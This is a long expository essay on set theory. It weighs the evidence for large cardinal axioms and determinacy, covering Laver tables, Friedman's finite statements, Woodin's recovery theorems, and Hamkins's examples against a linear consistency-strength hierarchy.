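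The open prediction is about finite multiplication tables, now called Laver tables. For each n, there is exactly one table on the numbers from 1 to 2ⁿ that obeys the self-distributive law and in which a ⋆ 1 = a + 1, except that the last number times 1 is 1. This is the table with four elements:

| ⋆ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Row repeats after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | two entries |
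| **2** | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | two entries |
| **3** | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | one entry |
| **4** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | four entries |

We can compute the entries from the law. For example, 2 is 1 ⋆ 1, so 1 ⋆ 2 = 1 ⋆ (1 ⋆ 1) = (1 ⋆ 1) ⋆ (1 ⋆ 1) = 2 ⋆ 2 = 4. The first row is 2, 4, 2, 4, which repeats after two entries, so its period is 2. In the tables with 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 elements, the first row has period 1, 1, 2, 4, 4 and 8, respectively.

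Laver proved from I3 that this period eventually exceeds every bound. Defining the tables requires no large cardinal, but Aguilera and Iannella report in *Non-dyadic Laver algebras* (2026) that every known proof of the growth uses I3. According to *Generalizations of Laver tables* (2018), a slightly weaker axiom is enough for some related theorems. Dehornoy recounts in *Laver's results and low-dimensional topology* (2014) that Aleš Drápal completed three steps of a direct proof before the combinatorics became too complicated to continue.

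Any proof that the periods grow without bound will have to go beyond PA. Let F(k) be the least n for which the first row of the table with 2ⁿ elements has period at least k. Aguilera and Iannella report that Renrui Qi showed in 2026 that F grows faster than every computable function that PA can prove is defined for all inputs. If PA proved that the periods grow without bound, it would also prove that F is defined for all inputs, which is impossible. ZFC is much stronger than PA and may still prove that the periods grow without bound. Computing more tables cannot refute the prediction, because the period could always grow again in a larger table.

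### Universes in the background of Fermat's Last Theorem

Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s relies on methods that Alexander Grothendieck had developed using universes. A universe is a set large enough to do ordinary mathematics inside. For example, the collection of all groups in it is itself a set. Uncountable universes are exactly the stages $V_\kappa$ where κ is inaccessible, a kind of large cardinal, so ZFC does not prove that any exist.

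In *How to choose new axioms for set theory?*, Fontanella reports Colin McLarty's finding that finite-order arithmetic is enough for the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. This theory has numbers, sets of numbers, sets of those sets, and so on for any finite number of levels, and it is far weaker than ZFC. Many mathematicians expect that PA can prove the theorem too, but nobody had shown this when Fontanella wrote.

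Fontanella notes that number theorists accepted Wiles's proof despite the inaccessible cardinals. She doubts that they would have thought it worth publishing if it had assumed the unproved Riemann hypothesis, and infers that mathematicians give large cardinal axioms a higher status than ordinary hypotheses. A simpler explanation is that number theorists regarded the universes as a convenience that an expert could remove. If so, Fermat's Last Theorem is only weak support for inaccessible cardinals. The cardinals made the methods behind the proof easier to organise, whereas Laver used I3 to answer a question that nobody had been able to answer any other way.

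### Finite statements that need large cardinals

Friedman has spent decades looking for simple statements that are interesting in their own right and cannot be proved without large cardinals. Statements that need large cardinals are easy to produce in principle, because a theorem of Yuri Matiyasevich lets one translate the consistency of any theory into the claim that a particular polynomial equation has no whole-number solutions. But such an equation is only a coded version of the consistency statement, and no mathematician would have thought of it otherwise.

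One of them concerns functions f and g that take several natural numbers as input. Apart from finitely many exceptions, their values must lie between two fixed multiples of the largest input, both greater than 1. Write f(A) for the set of values that f takes on inputs from A. Friedman's statement is that for any such f and g there are infinite sets A, B and C of natural numbers for which

- A and f(A) have no members in common, nor do C and g(B), and every member of A or f(A) belongs to C or g(B);
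- A and f(B) have no members in common, nor do C and g(C), and every member of A or f(B) belongs to C or g(C).

Rearranging the letters A, B and C gives 6,561 statements of this form. Friedman settled all but twelve of them with very weak axioms, and the remaining twelve are variants of the statement above. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Large Cardinals and Determinacy* (2013), that statement is equivalent, over a weak theory, to a soundness principle for ZFC with certain Mahlo cardinals. Under this principle, whenever ZFC with those cardinals proves that some computer search ends, the search does end. No finite computation could refute this principle, because refuting it would require knowing that a search runs forever.

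A universal sentence is easier to test. It states that every natural number has some property that a computer can check. In 2025 Friedman presented an explicitly universal sentence and linked it to Con(SRP). SRP is ZFC together with large cardinals that lie above the Mahlo cardinals and well below the measurable ones. A computer can check the instances in order, and if one fails, the sentence is false. If the sentence is equivalent to Con(SRP), a failed instance would also show that SRP is inconsistent. A finite computation can never confirm the sentence this way, because infinitely many instances would still be unchecked.

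Magidor, whom Fontanella quotes, treats the universal sentences that large cardinals prove as something like physical facts that experience has so far confirmed. Checking these sentences tests more than ZFC, which does not prove all of them, but it is still a test of consistency. A counterexample to a universal sentence is a finite calculation that even PA can reproduce. If a theory containing PA proves a false universal sentence, it also proves the counterexample and is inconsistent. Such a theory, if consistent, therefore proves only true universal sentences, even if its axioms about infinite sets are false.

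Friedman's sentences are therefore of limited use as evidence for large cardinals. *The Limits of Arithmetical Pluralism* argues that the choice between such a sentence and its negation depends on whether one can justify the cardinals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly treats the soundness principle as more evident than the combinatorial statement equivalent to it. If people believe the statement only because they believe in the cardinals, they cannot also use it to support the cardinals.

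### How much a passed test proves

Checks in ZFC have a similar limit. Suppose ZFC with a new axiom proves S, and ZFC alone proves or refutes S. The axiom fails the check only if ZFC refutes S, and then it is inconsistent with ZFC. So every axiom that is consistent with ZFC passes all such checks, whether or not it is true.

Verifiable consequences may provide little support for an axiom, as V = L illustrates. The natural numbers are the same in L as in the whole universe, so ZFC already proves any arithmetical statement that follows from V = L. V = L therefore has infinitely many verifiable consequences, yet most set theorists reject it. Fontanella similarly objects that no consequence of V = L or of the existence of a measurable cardinal has been refuted, although the two axioms are incompatible.

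Kant thinks that hidden use supports the truth of large cardinal axioms for those who believe there are correct axioms to find. The interviewees no longer doubted that these axioms are consistent, so she thinks the remaining question is whether they are true. But a consistent axiom was certain to pass the check, so passing gives no further reason to think it true. Any support for its truth has to come from the rest of Gödel's criterion, such as how much the axiom simplifies proofs and how many results it brings together.

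Simpler proofs are not a reliable sign of truth either. In 1971 Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski proved that adding an unprovable sentence to a theory like PA makes some proofs enormously shorter, even when the sentence is false. If φ is the new axiom, "φ or ψ" has a short proof for every ψ, while the old theory may need an extremely long one. A defender can fairly reply that these theorems are artificial. Gödel had in mind axioms that clarify a whole discipline, and Martin and Laver were answering questions that mathematicians cared about.

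Dehornoy, who proved Laver's theorem without I3, draws a more modest conclusion. In *Another use of set theory*, he compares the axiom to a catalyst and to the informal methods physicists use to find formulas that mathematicians later prove. He doubts that anyone would have looked for his much harder proof without Laver's. But he calls the truth of the axiom "rather a secondary question" once the axiom has led to a theorem, and he suggests that axioms closer to contradiction may be more useful for finding theorems.

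The published record is also selective. Set theorists rarely publish failed attempts to remove a large cardinal assumption from a proof, so nobody has counted how often they fail. We should therefore be cautious about claims that large cardinals are usually good guides to what ZFC proves. The bias matters less for evidence that large cardinals are consistent with ZFC, because anyone who had refuted a consequence of a measurable cardinal in ZFC would have had every reason to publish such a major result.

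Defenders also point out that physicists face the same difficulties. A false theory can make many correct predictions, and rival theories can agree on everything anyone has measured. Gödel's standard for accepting an axiom was that of a well-established physical theory. But a physicist can often design a new experiment to decide between two rivals, whereas no check in ZFC can decide between two axioms that are both consistent with it. Set theorists most want new axioms to settle statements that ZFC leaves open, and for those statements a defender needs some other kind of evidence.

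## Determinacy and large cardinals, the strongest case

Among axioms that settle open questions, determinacy has the most developed case. It claims that one player has a winning strategy in certain infinite games, and it answers the main questions that ZFC leaves open about definable sets of real numbers. Large cardinal axioms imply determinacy, and so do some of its consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the subject presents the case for determinacy as the strongest current example of extrinsic justification.

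### A game and a strategy

Player I wins the game on a set A if the infinite sequence of natural numbers that the two players produce belongs to A. Set theorists treat these sequences as real numbers, because each one codes an irrational number. If A is the set of sequences that are 0 from some point on, player II wins by playing 1 every time. She can win whenever A is countable. She lists its members as a₀, a₁, a₂, … and uses her first move to make the sequence differ from a₀, her second to make it differ from a₁, and so on.

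The axiom of determinacy, which Jan Mycielski and Hugo Steinhaus proposed in 1962, states that for every set A, one of the players has a winning strategy. It contradicts the axiom of choice. A strategy assigns a number to each finite sequence of earlier moves, so there are exactly as many strategies as real numbers. Choice lets us well-order the strategies so that each has fewer predecessors than there are reals. For each strategy in turn, we pick a sequence that could result when a player follows it and that we have not already picked. We keep the sequence out of A if the strategy is for player I and put it into A if the strategy is for player II, so the strategy can lose. An unused sequence is always available, because the opponent's free moves make as many results possible as there are reals, and we have used fewer than that. When we finish, neither player has a winning strategy for the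 game on A.

This argument produces a definable A only if some well-ordering of the reals is definable. Gödel's model L has a definable well-ordering of its reals, but ZFC does not prove that the whole universe has one. Someone who accepts choice can therefore still assume determinacy for definable sets. Neeman (2007) emphasises in *Determinacy in L(R)* that set theorists never studied full determinacy as an assumption about the whole universe, only about smaller models.

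The projective sets are one of two classes of definable sets that matter here. We build them from closed sets on the line, in the plane and in higher dimensions by repeatedly taking complements and projections. The projection of a set is the shadow it casts when we drop a coordinate. Projections of closed sets are the analytic sets, or Σ₁ sets (in full, $\Sigma^1_1$). Their complements are the Π₁ sets, the projections of Π₁ sets are the Σ₂ sets, and so on. A set that is both Σₙ and Πₙ is Δₙ.

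The other class consists of the sets of reals in L(ℝ), a model built in the same way as L but starting with all the real numbers. The projective sets appear at the first stage after that. The axiom of choice can fail in L(ℝ), because the model may not contain a well-ordering of the reals. So every set of reals in L(ℝ) might be determined, and most set theorists in this area defend the axiom that every such set is. Projective determinacy is the weaker claim that every projective set is determined.

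### Four questions about definable sets

French and Russian analysts of the early twentieth century hoped that definable sets would avoid the oddities that the axiom of choice produces. They studied three regularity properties:

- A set is measurable if it has a length in Lebesgue's sense.
- A set has the Baire property if it differs from some open set only by a meagre set. A meagre set is a union of countably many sets, each so sparse that even its closure contains no interval.
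- A set has the perfect set property if it is countable or contains a perfect set, which is a non-empty closed set with no isolated points. A perfect set has as many points as the whole line, so no set with this property is a counterexample to the continuum hypothesis.

In 1917 Nikolai Luzin and Mikhail Suslin proved that analytic sets have all three properties. Progress beyond analytic sets was so slow that in 1925 Luzin wrote of the measurability of the projective sets that "one does not know and one will never know" (quoted in Koellner 2009, *On the Question of Absolute Undecidability*).

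ZFC does not settle whether all projective sets are measurable, have the Baire property, or have the perfect set property. In L, some Σ₂ set is not measurable and lacks the Baire property, and some Π₁ set lacks the perfect set property. In 1965 Solovay started from a universe with an inaccessible cardinal and used forcing to build a model in which every projective set has all three properties. *Projective measure without projective Baire* (2020) proves that if the existence of a Mahlo cardinal is consistent with ZFC, then it is also consistent that every projective set is measurable while some Δ₃ set lacks the Baire property.

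The fourth question is about definable choices. To uniformize a set B in the plane is to pick exactly one point of B on each vertical line that meets it. The axiom of choice guarantees that this is possible, but the resulting set may be far more complicated than B. A class of sets has the uniformization property if every plane set in the class has a uniformization in the same class. Motokiti Kondô's work of 1937 established the property for Π₁ and Σ₂. ZFC doesn't settle which classes have it at the third level and above:

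| Level | V = L | Cohen's model | Projective determinacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Π₁ | Π₁ | Π₁ |
| 2 | Σ₂ | Σ₂ | Σ₂ |
| 3 | Σ₃ | neither | Π₃ |
| 4 | Σ₄ | neither | Σ₄ |

Under V = L the property stays on the Σ side from the second level on. Under projective determinacy it keeps alternating.

### How determinacy answers them

Each regularity property has a game that connects it to determinacy. For the perfect set property, the game starts with a set A of infinite sequences of 0s and 1s. Player I plays finite strings of digits, which may be empty, and player II answers each string with a single digit. Player I wins if the two players' moves, joined in order, form a sequence in A.

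If player I has a winning strategy, player II's free choices lead to different members of A, which together form a perfect set. Suppose instead that player II has a winning strategy, and take any x in A. If player I could always play a further stretch of x that player II answered with the next digit of x, the game would produce x and he would win. So there is a position, agreeing with x so far, from which she answers every further stretch of x with the wrong digit. That position determines the rest of x, because each digit is the opposite of her reply to the digits before it. There are only countably many positions, so A is countable.

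If A is projective, we can code the moves as natural numbers and get an ordinary game on a projective set. Projective determinacy therefore implies that every projective set has the perfect set property, and other games show that every projective set is measurable and has the Baire property. The same arguments, with a small modification, derive the theorem of Luzin and Suslin from Borel determinacy, which ZFC proves. So strengthening one principle, from Borel to projective determinacy, extends all three results.

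*Believing the Axioms. II* (Maddy 1988) recounts the longer history of the alternating pattern of uniformization. In a 1967 talk, John Addison discussed a closely related pattern among the projective sets. Some set theorists expected a measurable cardinal to continue the pattern of V = L, but more of them, including Gödel, expected alternation. Yiannis Moschovakis had a mathematical reason to expect it. He wanted to give the members of a set ordinal ranks that can be compared definably. If the points of a Π₁ set have ranks, each point of its projection can take the lowest rank found above it, which extends the ranking to Σ₂ sets. A point belongs to a Π₃ set if everything above it belongs to a Σ₂ set, so Moschovakis tried using the least upper bound of the ranks above it. But the points often all got the same rank, so the proof failed.

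Moschovakis thought the idea was too natural to be entirely wrong. In 1967 David Blackwell published a proof of an old theorem about analytic sets that used the determinacy of open games, and Moschovakis saw how to repair his argument. To compare x with y, two players build points one digit at a time, one above x and the other above y. The point x ranks no higher than y if the player building above y has a strategy that guarantees a point ranked at least as high as the opponent's. Determinacy ensures that any two points can be compared in this way. Martin found another proof independently, and the alternation followed at every level.

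Set theorists had expected this answer before they could derive it, so they counted the derivation in favour of determinacy. But they had extrapolated the alternating pattern from only two terms, Π₁ and Σ₂, which is very little evidence. Maddy notes that adding the open sets as an earlier term makes alternation look more natural, but that some people prefer to begin with the Borel sets, which removes the extra term.

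Moschovakis had a better argument. At the lowest level, the new method gives another proof of the classical theorem about Π₁ sets, using only games that ZFC proves determined. The higher levels under determinacy therefore look like a continuation of what ZFC already proves. The proofs from V = L, by contrast, rely on a definable well-ordering of the reals and explain nothing about Π₁ sets. Moschovakis's argument still rests on how well the theory fits together, and he wrote in 1980 that nobody claimed "direct intuitions" for or against determinacy.

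### Down to Woodin cardinals

Large cardinals offered a separate approach to the same questions. Solovay showed in 1965 that if a measurable cardinal exists, all Σ₂ sets are regular. Analytic determinacy has the same consequence, so a natural conjecture was that a measurable cardinal also implies analytic determinacy. Martin proved this in 1970.

More connections appeared over the next few years. ZF proves that every Σ₂ set is a union of ℵ₁ Borel sets, where ℵ₁ is the smallest uncountable size. A measurable cardinal gives the corresponding result for Σ₃ sets and ℵ₂, and determinacy in L(ℝ) gives it for Σ₄ sets and ℵ₃. Yet nobody could derive much more determinacy from a plausible axiom:

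| Year | Who proved it | Assumption | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | Solovay | A measurable cardinal | Σ₂ sets have all three regularity properties |
| 1970 | Martin | A measurable cardinal | Analytic sets are determined |
| 1978 | Martin | A rank-into-rank embedding | Π₂ sets are determined |
| 1984 | Woodin | A still stronger embedding | Sets of reals in L(ℝ) are determined |
| 1984 | Shelah and Woodin | n Woodin cardinals with a measurable above them | Σₙ₊₂ sets have all three regularity properties |
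| 1985 | Martin and Steel | n Woodin cardinals with a measurable above them | Πₙ₊₁ sets are determined |
| 1985 | Martin, Steel and Woodin | Infinitely many Woodin cardinals with a measurable above them | Sets of reals in L(ℝ) are determined |

Martin's 1978 theorem was awkward because it used an axiom near the top of the large-cardinal hierarchy to gain one more level of determinacy. In 1979 Hugh Woodin derived projective determinacy from a hypothesis that many now suspect is contradictory. Meanwhile, set theorists were trying to build an inner model with a supercompact cardinal in which a simple formula well-orders the reals, as one does in L. They kept failing because, as Woodin discovered in 1984, a supercompact cardinal makes every set of reals in L(ℝ) measurable, whereas a well-ordering of the reals in L(ℝ) would yield a nonmeasurable set there.

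According to Maddy, this left open whether determinacy needed far stronger axioms than measurability does or followed from the same ones. Martin and John Steel suspected the latter, and thought that whatever blocked the inner model would help prove determinacy. They were right, and the full proof appeared in Martin and Steel (1989), *A proof of projective determinacy*.

In Martin's 1970 proof, player II names ordinals as evidence that the sequence will stay outside an analytic set. The definition of a more complicated projective set has several quantifiers over the real numbers, and each one is a further obstacle to collecting such evidence. Neeman explains that Martin and Steel's proof replaces these with quantifiers over iteration trees, which are branching systems of models connected by elementary embeddings. The Woodin cardinals provide the embeddings, and each additional cardinal extends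 the proof to one more level of the projective hierarchy.

Neeman writes that the earlier research on determinacy was "to some extent done on faith", and that the faith was justified in 1985. Determinacy had passed a test it could have failed. If set theorists had built the inner model they were looking for, it would have shown that a supercompact cardinal is compatible with an undetermined set in L(ℝ), ending the hope of deriving determinacy from supercompact cardinals. But the test was of the connection between determinacy and large cardinals, so it gives a reason to believe determinacy only to someone who already has some confidence in Woodin cardinals.

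### Recovering determinacy from its consequences

Many false statements have attractive consequences, and incompatible axioms can have the same ones. Recovery theorems answer this worry, as they did for the axiom of choice. Woodin proved that determinacy in L(ℝ) follows if

- every set of reals in L(ℝ) is measurable and has the Baire property;
- within L(ℝ), uniformization holds for $\Sigma^2_1$ sets, whose definitions assert that some set of reals exists.

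Determinacy in L(ℝ) implies both conditions, so no rival axiom can provide them without also implying determinacy.

The two conditions differ greatly in strength. Solovay's forcing construction shows that the first requires only the consistency of an inaccessible cardinal. Determinacy in L(ℝ) yields an inner model with infinitely many Woodin cardinals, as Koellner reports, so adding the second condition greatly increases the strength. The second is also much harder to judge by intuition. Most people who think about it would like definable sets to have a length, but few have an opinion about $\Sigma^2_1$ uniformization before they study the subject.

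The result also depends on considering all of L(ℝ). Woodin asked whether projective determinacy follows if every projective set is measurable, has the Baire property and has a projective uniformization. His question is the twelfth problem in Caicedo and Löwe's survey, *The Fourteen Victoria Delfino Problems*. Steel answered no. Doebler's *The 12th Delfino Problem and universally Baire sets of reals* gives a proof that uses strong cardinals, which are too weak to yield projective determinacy.

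The corresponding question for single levels of the hierarchy has the same answer. In the canonical inner model with n + 1 Woodin cardinals, every Σₙ₊₂ set is measurable and has the Baire property, and the reals have a well-ordering definable at the next level. Hoffelner and Müller (2026), in *On a local variant of the 12th Delfino problem*, forced over the model with only n Woodin cardinals to obtain a model with the same properties in which the matching amount of determinacy fails. Someone who finds the good behaviour plausible for projective sets, but has no view about the rest of L(ℝ), therefore cannot infer projective determinacy from it.

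A different kind of recovery goes through inner models. According to Müller (2023), in *Determinacy Axioms and Large Cardinals*, the following are equivalent for each n:

- every Πₙ₊₁ set is determined;
- for every real number x, there is a particular countable model that is built from x, has n Woodin cardinals and is iterable.

Roughly, a model is iterable if its ordinals stay well-ordered however long one keeps stretching it with its own embeddings. *Projective Determinacy and Generic Absoluteness* (2025) gives a new proof that the existence of these models implies determinacy. Müller calls the equivalence surprising because the statement about games comes from descriptive set theory, while the one about models comes from a technical area seemingly unrelated to games.

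The equivalence doesn't extend to the cardinals themselves. Let κ be the smallest measurable cardinal. The stage $V_\kappa$ contains every set of reals and every strategy, so analytic sets are still determined there, but it contains no measurable cardinal. So a person can accept determinacy and the inner models that come with it while doubting that the universe contains large cardinals.

Koellner takes the agreement between two such different subjects as evidence that both are on the right track. But the equivalence is a theorem of ZFC, so it would hold even if both statements were false. It means that any support for one statement also supports the other. How much that adds depends on how much independent reason there was to believe in the inner models, and most of the people who find them plausible are those who study them.

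### Immunity to forcing

Determinacy also appears in attempts to limit what forcing can change. Forcing is the main way to show that a statement is independent of ZFC without a gain in strength. Joseph Shoenfield proved that forcing cannot change the truth of a Σ₂ sentence, which says that some real number is related in a simple way to all others. This is why nobody has used forcing to show that such a sentence is independent.

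Woodin extended this immunity to every sentence about L(ℝ), assuming a proper class of Woodin cardinals (that is, Woodin cardinals above every ordinal). Conversely, if there is a proper class of inaccessible cardinals and forcing cannot change the truth of any sentence about L(ℝ), then every set of reals in L(ℝ) is determined. Koellner adds that there are more forcing extensions with large cardinals, so the immunity doesn't come from making forcing harder to use.

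Forcing can still change whether the continuum hypothesis is true, whatever known large cardinals exist. But Müller and Sargsyan (2024) explain in *Gödel's Program in Set Theory* that, with a proper class of Woodin cardinals, L(ℝ) contains no counterexample to the hypothesis and forcing cannot add one there. Woodin found a principle called Sealing that would extend this immunity to forcing to a larger collection of well-behaved sets. He used a supercompact cardinal to force a model where Sealing holds, but nobody has shown that large cardinals imply it outright.

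Immunity to forcing is useful because it blocks the usual way of producing rival models, but it is weaker as a sign of truth. Forcing never changes what is true in L either, since L is the same in every forcing extension, and most set theorists do not take this as a reason to believe V = L. A defender can reply that L(ℝ) includes the new real numbers that forcing adds, so its immunity is not automatic. Even so, the converse theorem supports determinacy only for someone who thinks truths about L(ℝ) ought to be immune.

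### Incompatible theories that agree

Determinacy in L(ℝ) also follows from strong axioms introduced for other purposes. One is the proper forcing axiom, a strengthening of Martin's axiom. For a wide class of forcing constructions, it provides an object that meets any given ℵ₁ requirements at once. Another is that there is an ω₁-dense ideal on ω₁, the first uncountable ordinal. An ideal on ω₁ is a collection of subsets treated as negligible. It is ω₁-dense if there are ℵ₁ non-negligible sets such that every non-negligible set contains all but a negligible part of one of them.

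The proper forcing axiom contradicts the existence of an ω₁-dense ideal on ω₁. It implies Martin's axiom, and it also implies that there is exactly one infinite size between those of the natural numbers and the real line, so the continuum hypothesis fails. Martin's axiom and the failure of the continuum hypothesis together rule out such an ideal. Yet Steel derived determinacy in L(ℝ) from the proper forcing axiom, and Woodin derived it from the existence of the ideal.

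Both proofs use core model induction, Woodin's method for proving determinacy in stages through L(ℝ). Each stage uses the determinacy already established to build inner models with Woodin cardinals, which give determinacy for more sets. The method has derived determinacy from so many theories that Koellner describes it as lying in the "overlapping consensus" of all sufficiently strong natural theories. Someone unsure which of these theories is right can still accept what they have in common.

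Koellner's claim depends on the word "natural". Adding to V = L the statement that ZFC with a supercompact cardinal is consistent gives a very strong theory, which is consistent if that statement is true, but which refutes determinacy in L(ℝ). The claim therefore holds only if we exclude theories that get their strength from an added consistency statement. Excluding them seems reasonable, since mathematicians do not normally propose such theories as descriptions of the universe of sets, but this is a judgement rather than a theorem.

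The usual consistency proof for the proper forcing axiom also explains part of the agreement. It starts with a supercompact cardinal, which already implies determinacy in L(ℝ), and then uses forcing, so it is unsurprising that determinacy still holds in the resulting model. Steel's theorem is stronger because it derives determinacy from the axiom itself, however one obtains a model. Müller reports that core model induction runs into serious problems before it reaches a Woodin cardinal that is a limit of other Woodin cardinals, so it cannot yet show whether the agreement continues that far up.

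### Where proof ends and judgement begins

Each argument for determinacy in L(ℝ) combines a theorem, which a pluralist can accept too, with a judgement that nobody can prove in ZFC:

| Theorem | Judgement needed to infer determinacy |
|---|---|
| Regularity and $\Sigma^2_1$ uniformization in L(ℝ) imply it | Sets in L(ℝ) really do behave this well |
| Infinitely many Woodin cardinals with a measurable above them imply it | These cardinals exist |
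| Suitable inner models with Woodin cardinals imply it | These inner models exist |
| Given a proper class of inaccessibles, immunity to forcing implies it | The inaccessibles exist, and truths about L(ℝ) are immune |
| Several incompatible strong theories each imply it | At least one of these theories is true |

If the judgement in any row is right, determinacy holds. This makes the case stronger than any single argument in it, but the judgements are not independent. A proper class of Woodin cardinals, for example, would make the first four correct. If Woodin cardinals turned out to be inconsistent with ZFC, every judgement would be wrong, because determinacy in L(ℝ) implies that ZFC is consistent with the existence of infinitely many Woodin cardinals.

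Plausibility has also misled mathematicians before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of curves that fill a square, which once seemed impossible. Doubling a ball by rearranging its pieces also seemed impossible until Banach and Tarski proved it could be done. Their theorem gives some reason to want definable sets to be measurable, since then no simple definition could pick out the strange pieces. But mathematicians could have given a similar reason for rejecting such pieces altogether, and they would have been wrong, because the axiom of choice implies that the pieces exist.

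Defenders of determinacy often compare their case with physics, where data never logically imply a theory. In set theory, Woodin's recovery theorem shows that the desired consequences, which serve as the data, do imply the axiom, and the encyclopedia entry argues that results of this kind "seal the case". Such results rule out rival axioms with the same consequences, so the step from data to theory is much safer than in physics. But the data are much less certain. A physicist's data come from observation, whereas ZFC cannot prove that every set in L(ℝ) is measurable, and no experiment can check it.

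## Why unrelated theories line up by strength

Determinacy and Woodin cardinals come from different subjects, yet set theorists can turn a model of either into a model of the other. They have found many such links between large cardinals and statements about measure, games or infinite combinatorics. As a result, nearly all the theories that arise in ordinary mathematical work can be ranked in a single line by consistency strength, with large cardinal axioms marking the levels.

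Steel conjectured that every natural extension of ZFC has the same consistency strength as ZFC plus some large cardinal axiom, that any two of these extensions are comparable in strength, and that no sequence of them gets weaker forever. Meadows (2025) calls this conjecture *The Consistency Hierarchy Thesis*, which is also the title of the paper. Steel counts a theory as natural if set theorists have considered it because of some set-theoretic idea behind it. This definition is too vague for anyone to prove or refute the thesis, so the evidence for it is a long list of examples.

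### Three equivalences and how to prove one

| Statement | Subject | Large cardinal axiom of the same strength |
|---|---|---|
| Every projective set is measurable | Measure theory | An inaccessible cardinal |
| There is a precipitous ideal on ω₁ | Infinite combinatorics | A measurable cardinal |
| The axiom of determinacy (added to ZF) | Infinite games | Infinitely many Woodin cardinals |

An ideal on ω₁ specifies which subsets of ω₁ count as negligible. It is precipitous if forcing with the other subsets always produces an elementary embedding of V into a model whose ordinals are well-ordered.

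Each row needs two proofs. Set theorists usually get from the cardinal to the statement by forcing, and from the statement back to the cardinal by finding an inner model that contains it. The first row is an example.

Solovay started with an inaccessible cardinal κ and used forcing to make every ordinal below κ countable, so that κ became the first uncountable cardinal. Let A be a projective set in the new model. Its definition may mention a real number r, but r already belongs to an intermediate model in which κ is still inaccessible. That model has fewer than κ Borel sets, so there are only countably many of them in the final model. The union of those with length zero therefore also has length zero. Solovay showed that every x outside this union lies in a Borel set from the intermediate model whose points outside the union are either all in A or all not in A. So A differs from a countable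 union of Borel sets by at most a set of length zero, and is therefore measurable.

Shelah proved the other direction in 1984. He showed that if every projective set is measurable, then ω₁ is an inaccessible cardinal in L. If it were not, it would be the next cardinal in L after some λ. Since λ is countable in V, some real number r codes a list of the members of λ. The model L[r], built like L but starting from r, would then contain uncountably many real numbers and a definable well-ordering of them. Shelah used these to define a projective set that is not measurable, which contradicts the assumption. So ω₁ is inaccessible in L, and L is a model of ZFC with an inaccessible cardinal.

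The other two rows follow the same pattern. Forcing can turn a measurable cardinal into ω₁ and leave a precipitous ideal on it. Conversely, any precipitous ideal yields an inner model with a measurable cardinal. Woodin used forcing to get a model of determinacy from infinitely many Woodin cardinals, and determinacy yields an inner model with infinitely many Woodin cardinals.

Large cardinals also let set theorists compare statements that have no obvious connection. Meadows gives the example of precipitous ideals, whose existence has the strength of a measurable cardinal, and the determinacy of Δ₂ games, which has the strength of one Woodin cardinal. A Woodin cardinal is stronger than a measurable one, so the statement about games is stronger than the one about ideals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, going through large cardinals is often the only known way to compare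 two theories.

### A sentence and its negation that cannot be ranked

The order of all theories is far less tidy. Hamkins (2022), in *Nonlinearity and illfoundedness in the hierarchy of large cardinal consistency strength*, gives a short construction of two incomparable theories. Let T be PA + Con(PA). The technique behind Gödel's sentence G also yields a sentence η that states:

"For every proof of η in T, there is a proof of ¬η in T with a smaller code number."

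By Rosser's argument, T neither proves nor refutes η. Hamkins then uses two models of PA:

- T does not prove η, so T + ¬η has a model. Since η is false there, the model contains a proof of η with no smaller proof of ¬η. PA can verify this fact about particular code numbers, so in the model PA proves ¬η. In this model PA + η is therefore inconsistent, while PA + ¬η is consistent because Con(PA) holds.
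- T does not refute η, so T + η is consistent. By the second incompleteness theorem, it has a model in which T + η is inconsistent, which means that the model contains a proof of ¬η in T. Since η is true there, the smallest such proof has no proof of η below it. PA can verify this too, and it implies η. In this model PA + η is consistent and PA + ¬η is not.

So PA does not prove that the consistency of either theory implies that of the other. T actually proves neither η nor ¬η, so the proofs of them in these models have nonstandard code numbers, which come after 0, 1, 2 and all the other ordinary numbers.

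Hamkins uses a similar argument to show that whenever one theory is weaker than another, a third lies strictly between them. Repeating this gives an infinite sequence of theories, each weaker than the last, so the order is not well-founded either.

Most set theorists don't count η as an exception to the thesis, because nobody would have thought of it except to produce one. Meadows adds that ¬η is false of the ordinary natural numbers, so any model that satisfies it must contain nonstandard numbers. He thinks it would be strange to accept a theory that implies ¬η.

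### Hamkins's search for natural exceptions

*On the hierarchy of natural theories* (Walsh, 2021) connects the possibility of a natural exception of this kind to Maddy's advice that set theorists should prefer axioms that increase strength. If a natural sentence and its negation both increased strength, following the advice would lead to a contradiction. Nobody has found such a sentence, but Hamkins thinks set theorists have been too quick to dismiss the candidates.

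One of Hamkins's proposals starts from the statement "there are n inaccessible cardinals", which everyone accepts as natural, and lets a particular computer program specify n. ZFC cannot always prove which of two programs has the larger output, and Hamkins constructs programs for which the resulting statements are incomparable. Meadows objects that these programs never produce an output when run on ordinary numbers, and that constructing them requires the same kind of self-reference as η. Hamkins had anticipated the first objection with a variant stating that there are as many measurable cardinals as the program has steps. If the program never stops, this means there are infinitely many, but the statements are still incomparable.

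Another proposal is to list the axioms of ZFC cautiously, adding them in order but stopping if a proof is found in ZFC that ZFC is inconsistent. If ZFC + Con(ZFC) is consistent, no such proof exists, and the cautious list contains every axiom of ZFC. The cautious theory nevertheless has lower consistency strength than ZFC. If the list did stop, it would contain only finitely many axioms, and ZFC proves that any finite number of its axioms are consistent. So the cautious theory could be consistent even if ZFC were not. Someone more cautious could also stop on finding a proof that such a proof exists, which lowers the strength again, and this process can be repeated forever.

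Hamkins argues that this is natural because mathematicians would stop and reconsider if they found such a proof. But all these lists contain the same axioms, and they differ in strength because Con(T) depends on how one describes T. A defender of the thesis can insist on the usual description. The example still shows that the thesis is about descriptions of theories, which is easy to forget when the theories have familiar names.

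Hamkins also finds incomparable statements of the form "this set of polygonal tiles can cover the plane". One can design tiles that cover the plane if and only if a given program never stops, so questions about programs become questions about tiles. Tiling is a natural subject, but a defender can reply that these particular sets of tiles are not natural. Hamkins answers that computer scientists do not call the halting problem solvable just because people can usually tell whether the programs they write will stop.

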